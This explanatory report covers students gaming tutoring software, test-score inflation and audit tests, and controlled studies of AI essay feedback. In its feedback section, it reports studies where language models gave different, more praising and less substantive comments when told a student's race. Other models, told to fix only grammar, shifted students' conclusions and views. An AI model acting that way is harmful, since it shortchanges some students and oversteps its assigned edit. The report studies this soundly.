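Nobody tested what Edgenuity's pupils, the students in Taiwan or Pearson's candidates had learned. Researchers who study tutoring software have tested what students learn for more than 20 years. A tutoring program sets problems, checks each step as the student enters it and offers a series of hints, the last of which often contains the answer. Students game the program by clicking through the hints until the answer appears, or by entering 1, 2, 3, 4 in order until it accepts a number. Researchers reported something similar in 1973, in lessons delivered by teletype.

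Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, tested 70 American pupils aged about 12 to 14 before and after they learned to draw scatterplots with a tutoring program over two class periods. Observers used peripheral vision to watch one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, in a fixed order, and recorded what the pupil was doing. Pupils who gamed the program more often tended to score lower on the final test (a correlation of −0.38), and the link held after allowing for earlier knowledge and general achievement. Off-topic chat had a weaker link with scores (−0.19), which could have been chance, and staring into space had almost none.

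Pupils who game also tend to know less at the start, so Baker and colleagues compared pupils with similar first scores. Eight frequent gamers went from 8% on the first test to 44% on the second, while 24 pupils who started equally low (7%) and were never seen gaming reached 68%. With so few pupils, the gap was only marginally significant. The labels are also unreliable. Observers recorded gaming in about 3% of 563 observations and saw 17 pupils do it, so most of them were probably caught only once. Some "frequent" gamers may just have been observed at an unlucky moment.

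Software can monitor learners continuously. Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, analysed 402 seventh-graders who used ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform with hints and feedback on demand. A program labelled each 20-second clip of activity, about 224 clips per pupil. It detected gaming at least once in 94% of pupils, whereas Baker's observers saw it in 24%. The difference in how often pupils were observed helps explain the gap. Gaming took up only about 5% of clips, and eight random glances have only a one in three chance of catching a pupil who games 5% of the time. Almost every pupil games a little, so it isn't worth investigating every instance. About 9% of pupils gamed in at least a tenth of their clips.

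Vanacore and colleagues also estimated each pupil's tendency to game. Pupils at the 95th percentile scored about half a standard deviation lower on a later algebra test than pupils with an average tendency, after adjusting for earlier test results. This large gap could reflect discouragement or weak arithmetic as well as the gaming itself.

A randomised part of the study helps separate these explanations. Another 385 pupils worked on the same problems but got hints and feedback only after finishing each problem set, which removed the usual shortcuts. The average pupil did about a tenth of a standard deviation worse without immediate help. Pupils at that same threshold did about equally well in either version, and only those with an even stronger tendency to game seemed to gain from the delay. This suggests that removing the shortcuts won't close most of the gap. Gaming could still be part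 of the cause, because heavy gamers may have lost some useful help along with the shortcuts.

Baker and colleagues found that frequent gamers spent about as much time off task in other ways as pupils who never gamed (15% against 14%), which is evidence against boredom as the explanation. They suggested that gamers might care more about finishing than learning, or might give up on the steps they found hardest, where practice would help most. Baker, Roll and colleagues later tested the first idea in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* and found no correlation between gaming and a standard measure of performance goals.

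*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) fits the second idea better. In the study, ten university students thought aloud while using a chemistry tutor. During gaming, they often talked at greater length than at other times. They were more likely to be taking in information or noticing a mistake, and less likely to be planning. They were thinking, but they were reacting to each error instead of working out an approach. People who know a researcher is listening may well think more than a pupil alone at home, and ten students are too few to settle the matter.

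How much students game the software depends heavily on its design. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which features such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics. In Vanacore and colleagues' data, pupils gamed "check all that apply" questions more often than questions that required a number. A teacher who finds half the class gaming one exercise should probably look at the exercise first.

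For the same reason, a raw count of suspicious actions is a poor way to compare students. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* describes a measure that adjusts for how often each exercise is gamed, so a student who games exercises that few others game gets a higher gaming score than one who games only those that everybody games. On three datasets, this measure tracked learning better than the original detector. The same adjustment would work for essays by comparing a student's unedited resubmissions with the class average for that assignment.

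Gaming can also mislead the software. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling (2025)* cites a study in which students who gamed had almost flat learning curves, which is unusual with tutoring programs. It warns that data from such students can make teaching look more effective than it is. A program that counts a lucky guess as knowledge will also choose the wrong next exercise.

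## Check whether higher scores mean more learning

Submission records and essays can show how students raised their marks, but rarely whether they learned anything. Checking this requires an audit test, a second measure of the same ability that nobody has prepared for. If the higher marks reflect learning, students should do better on the audit test too.

### How an audit test works

Suppose a school prepares its eighth-graders for one writing test and also gives them another that plays no part in lessons. In the first year they average 60 on the prepared test, with a standard deviation of 12, and 100 on the audit test, with a standard deviation of 20. Two years later the new eighth-graders average 63.6 and 102. The two tests use different scales, so the school divides each gain by the first year's standard deviation:

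gain on the prepared test = 3.6 / 12 = 0.30 SD

gain on the audit test = 2 / 20 = 0.10 SD

share of the gain that carried over = 0.10 / 0.30 = one third

The school compares gains because comparing averages would be misleading. Pupils may find the audit test harder, or try less hard because nothing depends on it. If this is equally true in both years, it lowers both years' averages and doesn't change the gain.

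The other 0.20 SD isn't necessarily inflation. Suppose the prepared test asks only for arguments, and half of the audit test asks for stories. If pupils get 0.30 SD better at writing arguments and no better at writing stories, the audit test will show a gain of roughly 0.15 SD, even without any gaming. The gain on the prepared test would then overstate progress in writing generally, but not in writing arguments.

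Several other innocent things can open a gap between two tests.

| Reason for a gap | How to check |
|---|---|
| The tests cover different content | Compare gains on the questions they have in common |
| Pupils make less effort on the audit test than they used to | Count blank and one-line answers in each year |
| One test leaves out more pupils than before | Compare absences and exemptions in each year |
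| Only a few pupils took the audit test | Work out the margin of error |
| Pupils didn't know the main test's format at first | See whether most of the gain came in the second year of the test |
| This year's version of the main test is easier | Give both versions to similar groups |

An audit test can also miss score inflation. A trick that works on both tests, such as padding two essays marked by the same program, raises both scores and looks like learning. An audit test won't show losses in other subjects either.

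### Kentucky and Texas

Most American studies use the low-stakes National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit test. It covers a broad range of content, and each pupil answers only a sample of the questions.

Kentucky introduced a demanding new state test in the early 1990s. *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports that between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, a huge gain for two years, but slipped slightly on NAEP. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) gave test preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit for the early gains than improved knowledge or skills. Some of the gain from familiarity may only have corrected first-year scores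 that were too low because the format was strange to students.

Kentucky also made a real gain later. Its fourth-grade NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but the state had left some pupils out of the 1998 sample, which could have raised the average. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. So pupils can learn to read better under a state test that produced a useless gain in its first two years.

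The stakes were much higher in Texas, where pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to finish high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations. The state published the questions after each exam, and the next year's looked much the same. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared four-year gains on TAAS with those on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading, white pupils gained 0.31 SD on TAAS and 0.13 SD on NAEP between 1994 and 1998, so about 40% of the gain carried over to NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on TAAS, up to 0.49 SD, but only 0.15 SD on NAEP.

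TAAS therefore gave a misleading picture of inequality. The gap between black and white pupils on TAAS had been shrinking fast, and by 1998 it was about half the gap on NAEP, which had grown slightly. Some of the difference may come from TAAS being too easy, because pupils who already score near the top can't gain much, and more of those pupils were white.

The results for fourth-grade mathematics look better. Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 SD on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, clearly more than pupils nationally, though they gained even more on TAAS. Another team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein and colleagues worked, had recently praised the state's NAEP gains. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that Klein and colleagues' less flattering paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Both teams agreed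 that Texas pupils had improved on NAEP, but they used different data and methods and disagreed about how unusual the gains were.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests, two in science and one in mathematics, to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the pupils took TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between school averages of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average in TAAS mathematics was almost unrelated to its average on any of the three (−0.07 to 0.03).

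Individual pupils' TAAS mathematics scores did correlate with their scores on the other tests, at 0.46 to 0.48. One would expect this pattern if some schools had found ways to raise everybody's TAAS score without improving what the other tests measured. The able pupils in each school would still score higher than their schoolmates, but the school's average would be a poor guide to what its pupils knew. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise because the 20 schools came from one part of the state and weren't representative of it.

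Older students' pass rates on two tests also moved in opposite directions. Haney reports in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* that the share of students passing all three parts of the TAAS exit exam rose by 20% between 1994 and 1997, while the share passing all three parts of a college readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. This comparison is weaker than the one with NAEP because the students who took the readiness test in 1997 may have differed from those who took it in 1994.

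### Comparisons across many states

Kentucky and Texas may not be typical, since they drew attention partly because their gains were so large. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found considerable inflation in four states with quite different testing systems. Over two years in the 1990s, scores on the states' own tests rose by an average of 0.08 SD more than their NAEP scores. Andrew Ho found the same average difference across 26 states for 2003 to 2005.

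The most thorough estimate is in *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which matched state and NAEP results in reading and mathematics for grades 4 and 8 from 2009 to 2024. It excluded cases where a state had changed its test or pass marks in between, and left out 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic. This gave 628 pairs of two-year trends, with an average gap of about 0.05 SD between the two trends in a pair. The table gives the average change in each period, in SD.

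| Period | State tests | NAEP | Gap | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | 0.094 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 133 |
| 2011–13 | 0.043 | 0.045 | −0.001 | 142 |
| 2013–15 | 0.084 | −0.001 | 0.085 | 26 |
| 2015–17 | 0.033 | −0.007 | 0.040 | 105 |
| 2017–19 | 0.038 | −0.018 | 0.055 | 93 |
| 2022–24 | 0.050 | −0.002 | 0.052 | 129 |

In every period since 2013, the average state reported progress while NAEP scores stayed flat or fell slightly. The gap is a little over half the size that earlier studies found, and there was none in 2011–13. The paper doesn't attribute the gap to any one cause. Score inflation would produce it, but so would schools teaching their state's curriculum well when NAEP doesn't quite match that curriculum.

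The paper also measures how unreliable one comparison can be. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils in about 100 schools for each state, subject and grade, so its results depend partly on which pupils are drawn. Its two-year trends have a reliability of 0.49, which means that about half of the variation between states' trends comes from chance in the sampling. Since 2015 the reliability has been lower, at 0.38.

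Suppose a state's score on its own mathematics test rises by 0.05 SD more than its NAEP score over two years. The typical error in a single NAEP trend is 0.044 SD, so the margin of error is about 0.09 either way, and the true gap could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.14. That range is too wide to show either that the state's gains are fake or that NAEP has confirmed them. The errors mostly cancel when averaged over 628 pairs, so the 0.05 can be trusted as an average. The Texas reading gaps, at 0.18 SD and more, are too large for this kind of error to explain.

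State test scores still help predict NAEP scores. Judging from the paper's estimates for 2009 to 2024, if a state's own test scores rise by 0.10 SD more than the average state's, its NAEP score can be expected to rise by about 0.02 SD more than average. Using both tests gives a typical error of 0.026 SD, compared with 0.044 SD for NAEP alone. A school with a small audit test and many machine marks is in a similar position, so the machine marks are still worth keeping.

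### Predictable questions

Koretz attributes most score inflation to repetition in tests. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) identifies the core problem as the same content and styles of question coming back every year, while other content never appears. For example, a test might always show straight-line graphs sloping upwards, though nobody thinks downward slopes matter less. Some of the repetition is deliberate, because similar questions make it easier to put this year's scores on the same scale as last year's. The paper cites a study of the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam, in which questions that copied both the content and the style of an earlier one were generally easier than questions that shared only its mathematics.

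New York is the best-documented example. In the first three years of its eighth-grade mathematics test, average scores rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) report in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* that the state's education commissioner and the head of its board of regents publicly called the results misleading and promised less predictable tests.

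Jennings, Bearak and Koretz found that the gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils on New York's state mathematics tests had narrowed because of questions on standards that the tests assessed predictably. An earlier study by Shen found that schools, especially those with many disadvantaged pupils, improved more on questions that were easier to teach to. Teachers drilling those questions would explain both results, though neither proves that they did. Other research has found that teachers in poorer schools spend more time on test-style exercises.

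Jacob's detailed study of Texas test questions is a reason not to blame predictability for everything. Differences in the skills tested and in question format explained why fourth-graders improved more on TAAS than on NAEP, but they couldn't explain the trend among eighth-graders.

An automated essay scorer is probably more predictable than any of these tests. The questions may change each year, but the same program, with the same weights or instructions, marks every answer until someone updates it.

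### The case against the inflation studies

Richard Phelps, a testing researcher, thinks high stakes have been blamed for a problem that has another cause. In Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, he argues that the usual evidence against high stakes amounts to a 1991 study of one unnamed district, some patterns in scores from a federal programme, and the reports of John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor. In 1987 Cannell noticed that every state was scoring above the national average on elementary achievement tests. Districts bought these tests off the shelf and gave them to their own pupils. Staff could look at the questions beforehand, allow extra time, reuse the same version every year and even mark the tests themselves.

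Phelps points out that only one of the tests in Cannell's data, from Texas, had official consequences. Scores were inflated anyway, so he concludes that the cause was lax security. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research* adds that studies of test coaching go back almost a century and mostly find modest effects, which doesn't fit with inflation of half a standard deviation or more.

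Koretz and colleagues reply that most of the smaller estimates come from studies of private SAT coaching, which differs from a school reorganising a year of lessons around a test. They also consider those studies weaker, because students who pay for coaching differ from those who don't, and researchers have to adjust for that statistically. Studies of school tests mostly compare the same pupils, or randomly equivalent groups, on two tests.

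Phelps's list of evidence also leaves out the Kentucky and Texas comparisons with NAEP, and estimates across dozens of states have made the evidence much broader. Detailed studies of single states are still few, however. In Cech's report, Koretz says officials often turned him down when he asked to check whether their scores were inflated. The Nonpartisan Education Review finds it hard to believe that he couldn't find one willing district among thousands.

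Phelps is probably right that lax security explains some score inflation. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) reports that graders of New York's high-school exit exams had been raising the scores of 40% of the students who fell just short of passing. Better security would stop that, and so would an automated scorer, which applies the same rule to a student one mark below the pass as to everyone else. Lax security is a less convincing explanation for gains concentrated on the most predictable content, since a teacher who had seen the exam could help students with all of it.

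Much of the disagreement is about what to call "high stakes". Koretz and his colleagues counted newspaper coverage and pressure from superintendents, while Phelps counts only consequences written into law or regulations. Both agree that scores can rise without learning where nobody's job or diploma depends on them.

### Hiding the audit inside the test

Separate audit tests have practical problems. NAEP covers only a few grades and doesn't run every year, a school may have no second test at all, and pupils who know a test doesn't count may not try. Koretz and Béguin propose a "self-monitoring" test, which builds the audit into the main test by mixing a few unfamiliar questions on the same subject with the usual ones. Pupils who have learned the subject should do reasonably well on both kinds, but those who have prepared only for the usual questions will do much worse on the unfamiliar ones.

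An unfamiliar question covers either important content that the test has always skipped or familiar content in an unfamiliar style. For example, an audit question of the second kind could identify pupils who have memorised 3:4:5 instead of learning Pythagoras' theorem by allowing calculators and having an answer that isn't a whole number.

Koretz and colleagues tried the idea three times on New York's mathematics tests, where they already knew that scores were inflated:

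- In a trial of new questions that didn't count towards pupils' marks, they added six audit questions to each version.
- In the real test, they hid up to four audit questions among the trial questions that every version contains.
- When the state lengthened its tests and began to cover neglected parts of the curriculum, they used the newly covered questions as the audit.

An unfamiliar question may simply be harder, so a lower score on it proves nothing. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap between usual and unfamiliar questions was wider for pupils whose teachers had the strongest reason to drill them. These were mainly "bubble" pupils, who had scored just below the proficiency mark the year before and whose improvement would count most for the school. If bubble pupils do 8 percentage points better on the usual questions than on the audit questions, and other pupils do 5 points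 better, the extra 3 points suggest drilling. (These figures are invented.)

In many of the trials the gap was wider for bubble pupils or in poorer schools, as the researchers had expected. Several others showed no such difference. Differences were hard to detect because each pupil answered only a handful of audit questions, and the first trial used small samples of pupils who had little reason to try. The method looks promising, but schools can't yet use it to measure how much of their gain is real. Audit questions also lose their value once teachers have seen them, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

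### Auditing an automated scorer

People designed all the tests in these studies, and none of the studies followed students who had practised with an automated scorer. The reasons for score inflation seem likely to apply to automated scoring too, since students can adapt to a scorer as teachers adapt to a test, but the size of the effect could be quite different. A student who gets a mark within seconds may find shortcuts in weeks that took schools years to find, or may learn faster from the quick feedback.

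Auditing an essay scorer also takes an extra step. With a multiple-choice test the marking is beyond dispute, so the auditor only has to change the questions. Essay marks can rise because students have adapted to the program that marks them, or because they have practised only one kind of essay. Changing the marker and the task separately makes it possible to tell these apart. Suppose a school has kept its essays from September and June, and finds these gains:

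| Task | Marker | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The usual kind of essay | Automated scorer | 0.30 SD |
| The same essays | Human readers | 0.20 SD |
| An unfamiliar kind of essay | Human readers | 0.10 SD |

The gain shrinks by about 0.10 SD when people mark the same essays, which suggests that students have learned to write what the program scores highly. It shrinks by another 0.10 on the unfamiliar task, which suggests that their practice was too narrow. The readers should get the September and June essays mixed together without dates, because people who expect improvement tend to see it. Students should write the unfamiliar essay under supervision, because otherwise the gain may come from a chatbot.

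Human markers are less consistent than a program, which makes gains look smaller. Random differences between markers increase the spread of the marks, and the school divides the gain by that spread. If the human marks have a reliability of 0.64, a true gain of 0.30 SD will appear as 0.30 × √0.64 = 0.24 SD. This alone could explain some of the drop between the first two rows of the table, so it is worth averaging two people's marks for each essay.

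One class is too small for these comparisons. Suppose that individual students' changes on the two measures are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.9 on each. With 30 students, a gap of 0.20 SD between the two gains has a margin of error of about 0.46 SD, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 students, the margin is about 0.12 SD. A single teacher is better off reading a few pairs of essays closely. A school district or a vendor with thousands of users has enough students, so sample size is no reason to skip the comparison.

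## Check what AI feedback and suggestions do to students' writing

Revision tools that give no mark still affect what students write, even though there are no rising scores to audit. A student with half an hour to revise will mostly work on whatever the comments mention. If the comments point out six spelling mistakes and a weak opening, the student fixes those and leaves alone the paragraph whose argument doesn't follow, perhaps assuming it is fine.

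A revised draft shows little about what the student learned. A student may paste in a better paragraph and learn nothing, or puzzle over a comment about her argument, hand in much the same essay, and write a better one next month. Students could also end up making the same points as their classmates, which nobody would notice by reading the essays one at a time. So a school needs to measure three outcomes separately: how much the draft improves, whether the student's later writing improves, and how similar the class's essays become.

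| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| The revised draft | Readers who don't know who used the tool compare final drafts |
| The next unaided piece | Students write on a new question, under supervision, a week or more later |
| The variety of writing across the class | Compare the essays with one another, not with a rubric |

The unaided piece does the same job as an audit test.

### The draft and the next essay

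*Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial with 459 upper-secondary pupils learning English as a foreign language. All of them wrote an argumentative essay, then about 200 revised it using comments from GPT-3.5-turbo and about 250 revised it without comments. The pupils with AI comments improved their essays by 0.19 SD more than the others, which would move an average pupil to about the 57th percentile of the group without comments. They also reported more motivation (0.36 SD) and more positive emotions (0.34 SD). An automated scorer measured the improvement, so some of it may be polish that raises automated scores.

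According to The Hechinger Report, the pupils who had received AI comments wrote no better than the others on a new essay topic. This is not surprising, because one round of comments is very little teaching. The trial also didn't compare AI comments with a teacher's, and pupils told to revise without guidance are a weak comparison group.

Meyer told the chatbot to give criticism without praise, because a 2023 study found that general praise from teachers left students thinking their work was already good enough. Teachers later asked her to put the praise back. The trial didn't test whether leaving it out made any difference.

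Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, studied 354 students in an introductory economics course. Eleven teaching assistants commented on the students' drafts, either alone or with suggestions from an AI program. Half the students got the AI-assisted comments on the first assignment, and the other half got them on the second.

For each rubric item, the program finds the relevant sentences in the essay, checks whether they satisfy the item and drafts a comment. One student had analysed the market for oat milk but not the market for almond milk, which the rubric also required. The program suggested asking the student how consumers choose between the two. The assistant had to approve or rewrite each comment before the student saw it.

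Students who got the AI-assisted comments wrote revisions that were 0.50 SD better, and the gain was larger when assistants had used more of the suggested criticism. But the two groups did equally well on a test after the revision. Students with better revisions did tend to get higher test scores, though stronger students would probably do better at both regardless of the comments. The revisions probably improved without a gain on the test because rubric-based comments show students which points are missing. Adding those points improves the essay, even if the student couldn't have found them alone and won't find what's missing from the next essay.

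### What students keep after using a chatbot

Students often use a general chatbot instead of a feedback program. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. Randomly chosen students could use AI, including a ChatGPT account, and the rest could use only ordinary sources. Everyone then took a knowledge test without help. A week later they took another test and wrote a new essay on the same topic, again without help. Nobody had told them about this follow-up, and hardly any had prepared.

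Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the group without AI, which averaged 56.3% correct. The table gives this and other differences from the group without AI in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | First session | A week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, everyone allowed AI | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| Essay quality, everyone allowed AI | +0.34 | +0.24 |
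| Essay quality, students who used AI mainly for explanations | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Essay quality, students who used it for both | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Essay quality, students who had AI do the work | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had AI do the work wrote by far the best essays in the first session, but their advantage was gone by the next week. A teacher who saw only the first essays would have misjudged who was learning. However, this group was only about seven people, or 9% of the AI users, and they had chosen to work that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

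The overall gains a week later are also uncertain. If AI access had no effect, differences at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time for the test and 8% for the essay. During the first test, students in the AI group broke the rules more often, and leaving out those who admitted this cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

Some of the findings changed as Contractor and Reyes revised the paper. In March 2026, they reported that students who used AI gained 0.25 SD on the first test and wrote essays that were about 7% longer, with shorter sentences and simpler vocabulary. In the October version, the test gain is slightly larger, but the changes in length, readability and vocabulary are small enough to be due to chance. The share of users classified as having AI do the work fell from 32% in July, when a language model sorted the chat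 logs, to 9% in October, when a research assistant read them. Under both methods, this group's advantage in essay quality disappeared within a week.

The experiment tested access to AI, not marking by AI. Students earned lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays, but they saw no mark while they wrote, so the results don't show how they would use a chatbot to get a higher score from an automated scorer. They also all had the same limited time, whereas students doing homework may use AI to finish sooner and could learn less as a result. Even in the laboratory, those with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which may suit a biology course better than a writing course.

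Contractor and Reyes also review six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, steering learners towards explanations, hints or their own notes raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one experiment, high-school students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 scored 0.19 SD lower on a later unaided exam than students without AI, and a version that withheld answers removed almost all of that loss. In another, written guidance led learners to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise exam scores. Few of these experiments measured writing. Elsewhere, a 2025 study by Lira and colleagues found a gain of 0.41 SD on a cover-letter writing test 24 hours after the AI help.

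### Different comments on the same essay

Feedback can also steer students in different directions. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), a Stanford study, used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is natural. The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama comment on each essay in the role of a middle-school English teacher. They then added one sentence to the instructions, such as "The student is Black / African American", and had the models comment on the same essays again.

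Tan and colleagues compared the comments produced under each description with comments on the same essays under a contrasting description, such as white or male, or under no description. For each description, they listed the 20 words that most distinguished its comments, then measured what share of the feedback those words made up. The last column is the average share without a description plus their estimated increase.

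| Description added | Words on the list include | Share without description | Share with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | powerful, perspective, systemic | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | respect, academic, polished | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| English language learner | spelling, verb, tense | 4.9% | 8.7% |
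| Learning disability | shorter, simpler, easier | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Below academic standards | spelling, error, unclear | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting | 5.8% | 10.1% |

The share of the feedback made up of the researchers' chosen words nearly tripled for essays labelled as written by Black students and hardly changed for those labelled as written by girls. The researchers chose these words because they were more common in the labelled feedback, so some increase was bound to appear. Even the large increases amount to a few words in a hundred, which a teacher reading one set of comments would probably miss.

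The comments' omissions matter more for learning. Feedback for supposed English learners used words such as "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. Feedback on essays labelled as written by Black students contained more praise and used words such as "unclear", "evidence" and "claim" less often. Feedback for supposedly white students concentrated on argument and evidence. If this happened all year, one pupil would practise building an argument while another who had written an identical first essay would practise spelling or receive praise. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white teachers, likewise gave minority students more praise and less criticism, sometimes for fear of seeming racist.

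The study didn't measure pupils' learning, it used only two assignments, and its models are now old. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the instructions gave a name typical of a race or gender instead of stating the race or gender directly. Few teachers would type in a pupil's race, but FutureEd's *AI Essay Feedback Differs by Student Race and Gender, Study Finds* points out that learning platforms already hold such information and may pass it to the model. Tan recommends that teachers read the comments before pupils do, though this loses some of the speed that makes the tools attractive.

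A school can repeat the test on its own tool by submitting the same 20 essays under different student profiles and counting how many comments concern argument and how many concern grammar. If the counts differ, removing personal details from what the model receives is an easy first step, though it may not be enough because models can infer some of those details from the writing. Some differences are deliberate, since an English learner may need more help with verbs. But the tool should base that help on the verbs in the essay, without commenting less on the argument.

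### When essays become more alike

Suggestions can improve each essay while making a class's essays more similar, an effect researchers call homogenisation. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises the earlier experiments. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people were less varied when the writers used a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. A student whose own work improves has no reason to avoid this, and a marker who grades one essay at a time won't penalise it.

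*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* cites a 2025 analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. But the paper notes that most such studies compare texts written entirely by AI with texts written entirely by people, and that most students who use AI do something in between.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 American adults to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the 45 people without it. The other 27 had it write much of the text. Their essays clustered together, apart from the human ones, used about half as many pronouns, and were 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question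 than essays by the group without AI. These heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them.

People chose how much to use the model, so some of the difference may come from who they were. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness might be more likely to let a chatbot write the essay, and also more likely to write a neutral one without it.

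The other part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, along with an expert's comments and the students' revisions. They gave the first drafts and the comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), with instructions that ranged from improving the essay to correcting only its grammar. The students' revisions were small and changed the essays' meaning in many different directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in the same direction, generally towards supporting self-driving cars.

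This happened even when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only grammar. With minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. One grammar correction changed a student's conclusion that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars into a statement that it wasn't ready until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages. Students who accept or reject each change might catch this, but the models in the study returned whole essays. Before allowing "grammar only" help, teachers may want to compare a few conclusions from before and after such edits.

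Contractor and Reyes found no homogenisation. To measure it, they used a program that turns each essay into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They compared the lists with a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity of A and B = (sum of the products of matching numbers) / (length of A × length of B)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score around 0. The score for a whole class is the average over every pair of essays, which for 30 essays means 435 pairs.

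Essays by students without AI access had an average similarity of 0.788 to other essays on the same question, and having access changed this by only 0.003. Essays on the same topic but a different question averaged 0.72. Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended questions leave room for many good answers.

It may also matter that only 29% of the students who were allowed to use AI drafted text with it. Suppose that essays drafted with AI have a similarity of 0.90 to each other and that all other pairs stay at 0.79. Both essays are drafted with AI in only 8% of pairs (0.29 × 0.29), so the class average rises by less than 0.01. If 90% of the class drafted with AI, 81% of pairs would be of this kind and the average would rise by 0.09. A pilot in which few students draft with AI can therefore miss a loss of variety that appears once most of them do.

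The tool's design might help too. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) raises the possibility that a single general assistant pulls many writers towards the same ideas, while several specialised ones could expose them to a wider range but might also distract them.

### Ten years of student reports

Comparing students' work from before and after chatbots arrived can show longer-term changes than experiments, which last a few hours or a term. *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*, from the University of Warwick, analyses 4,820 reports that 2,000 psychology undergraduates wrote between 2016 and 2025. The researchers registered their analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the striking trends. Words associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve", became much more common after its release in 2022, peaked in 2024 and declined in 2025,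 possibly because students had learned to hide the signs of using it. The tone of the reports also changed after 2022, but their grades did not.

The timing suggests that chatbots caused the change in wording, and "delve" is unlikely to have become popular for another reason. The change in tone is harder to attribute, because students who arrived after 2022 had also spent part of their schooling in the pandemic, and teaching or assignments may have changed in the same years. Newer models may use different words, so the decline in 2025 doesn't show that students used AI less.

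Grades could stay the same because AI improved nothing examiners care about, or because examiners became stricter as reports improved. Suppose 40% of students used AI and it raised their marks by 3 points each. The average would rise by 1.2 points, but examiners who had become used to polished prose could cancel that out by marking everyone 1.2 points more strictly. Students who wrote without AI would then lose 1.2 points for work as good as before. Marking old and new reports together without dates, as with the September and June essays, would show whether standards had changed. It wouldn't show what students had learned, because they could get help with the reports.

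## Trace what a recommender steers learners towards

A recommender chooses what a student works on, whereas a feedback tool comments on work the student has already begun. The recommender's influence is harder to notice because nobody sees the exercises and courses it didn't offer. Buyers can predict much of its effect by asking how it chooses and how it defines success.

### Estimating what a learner knows

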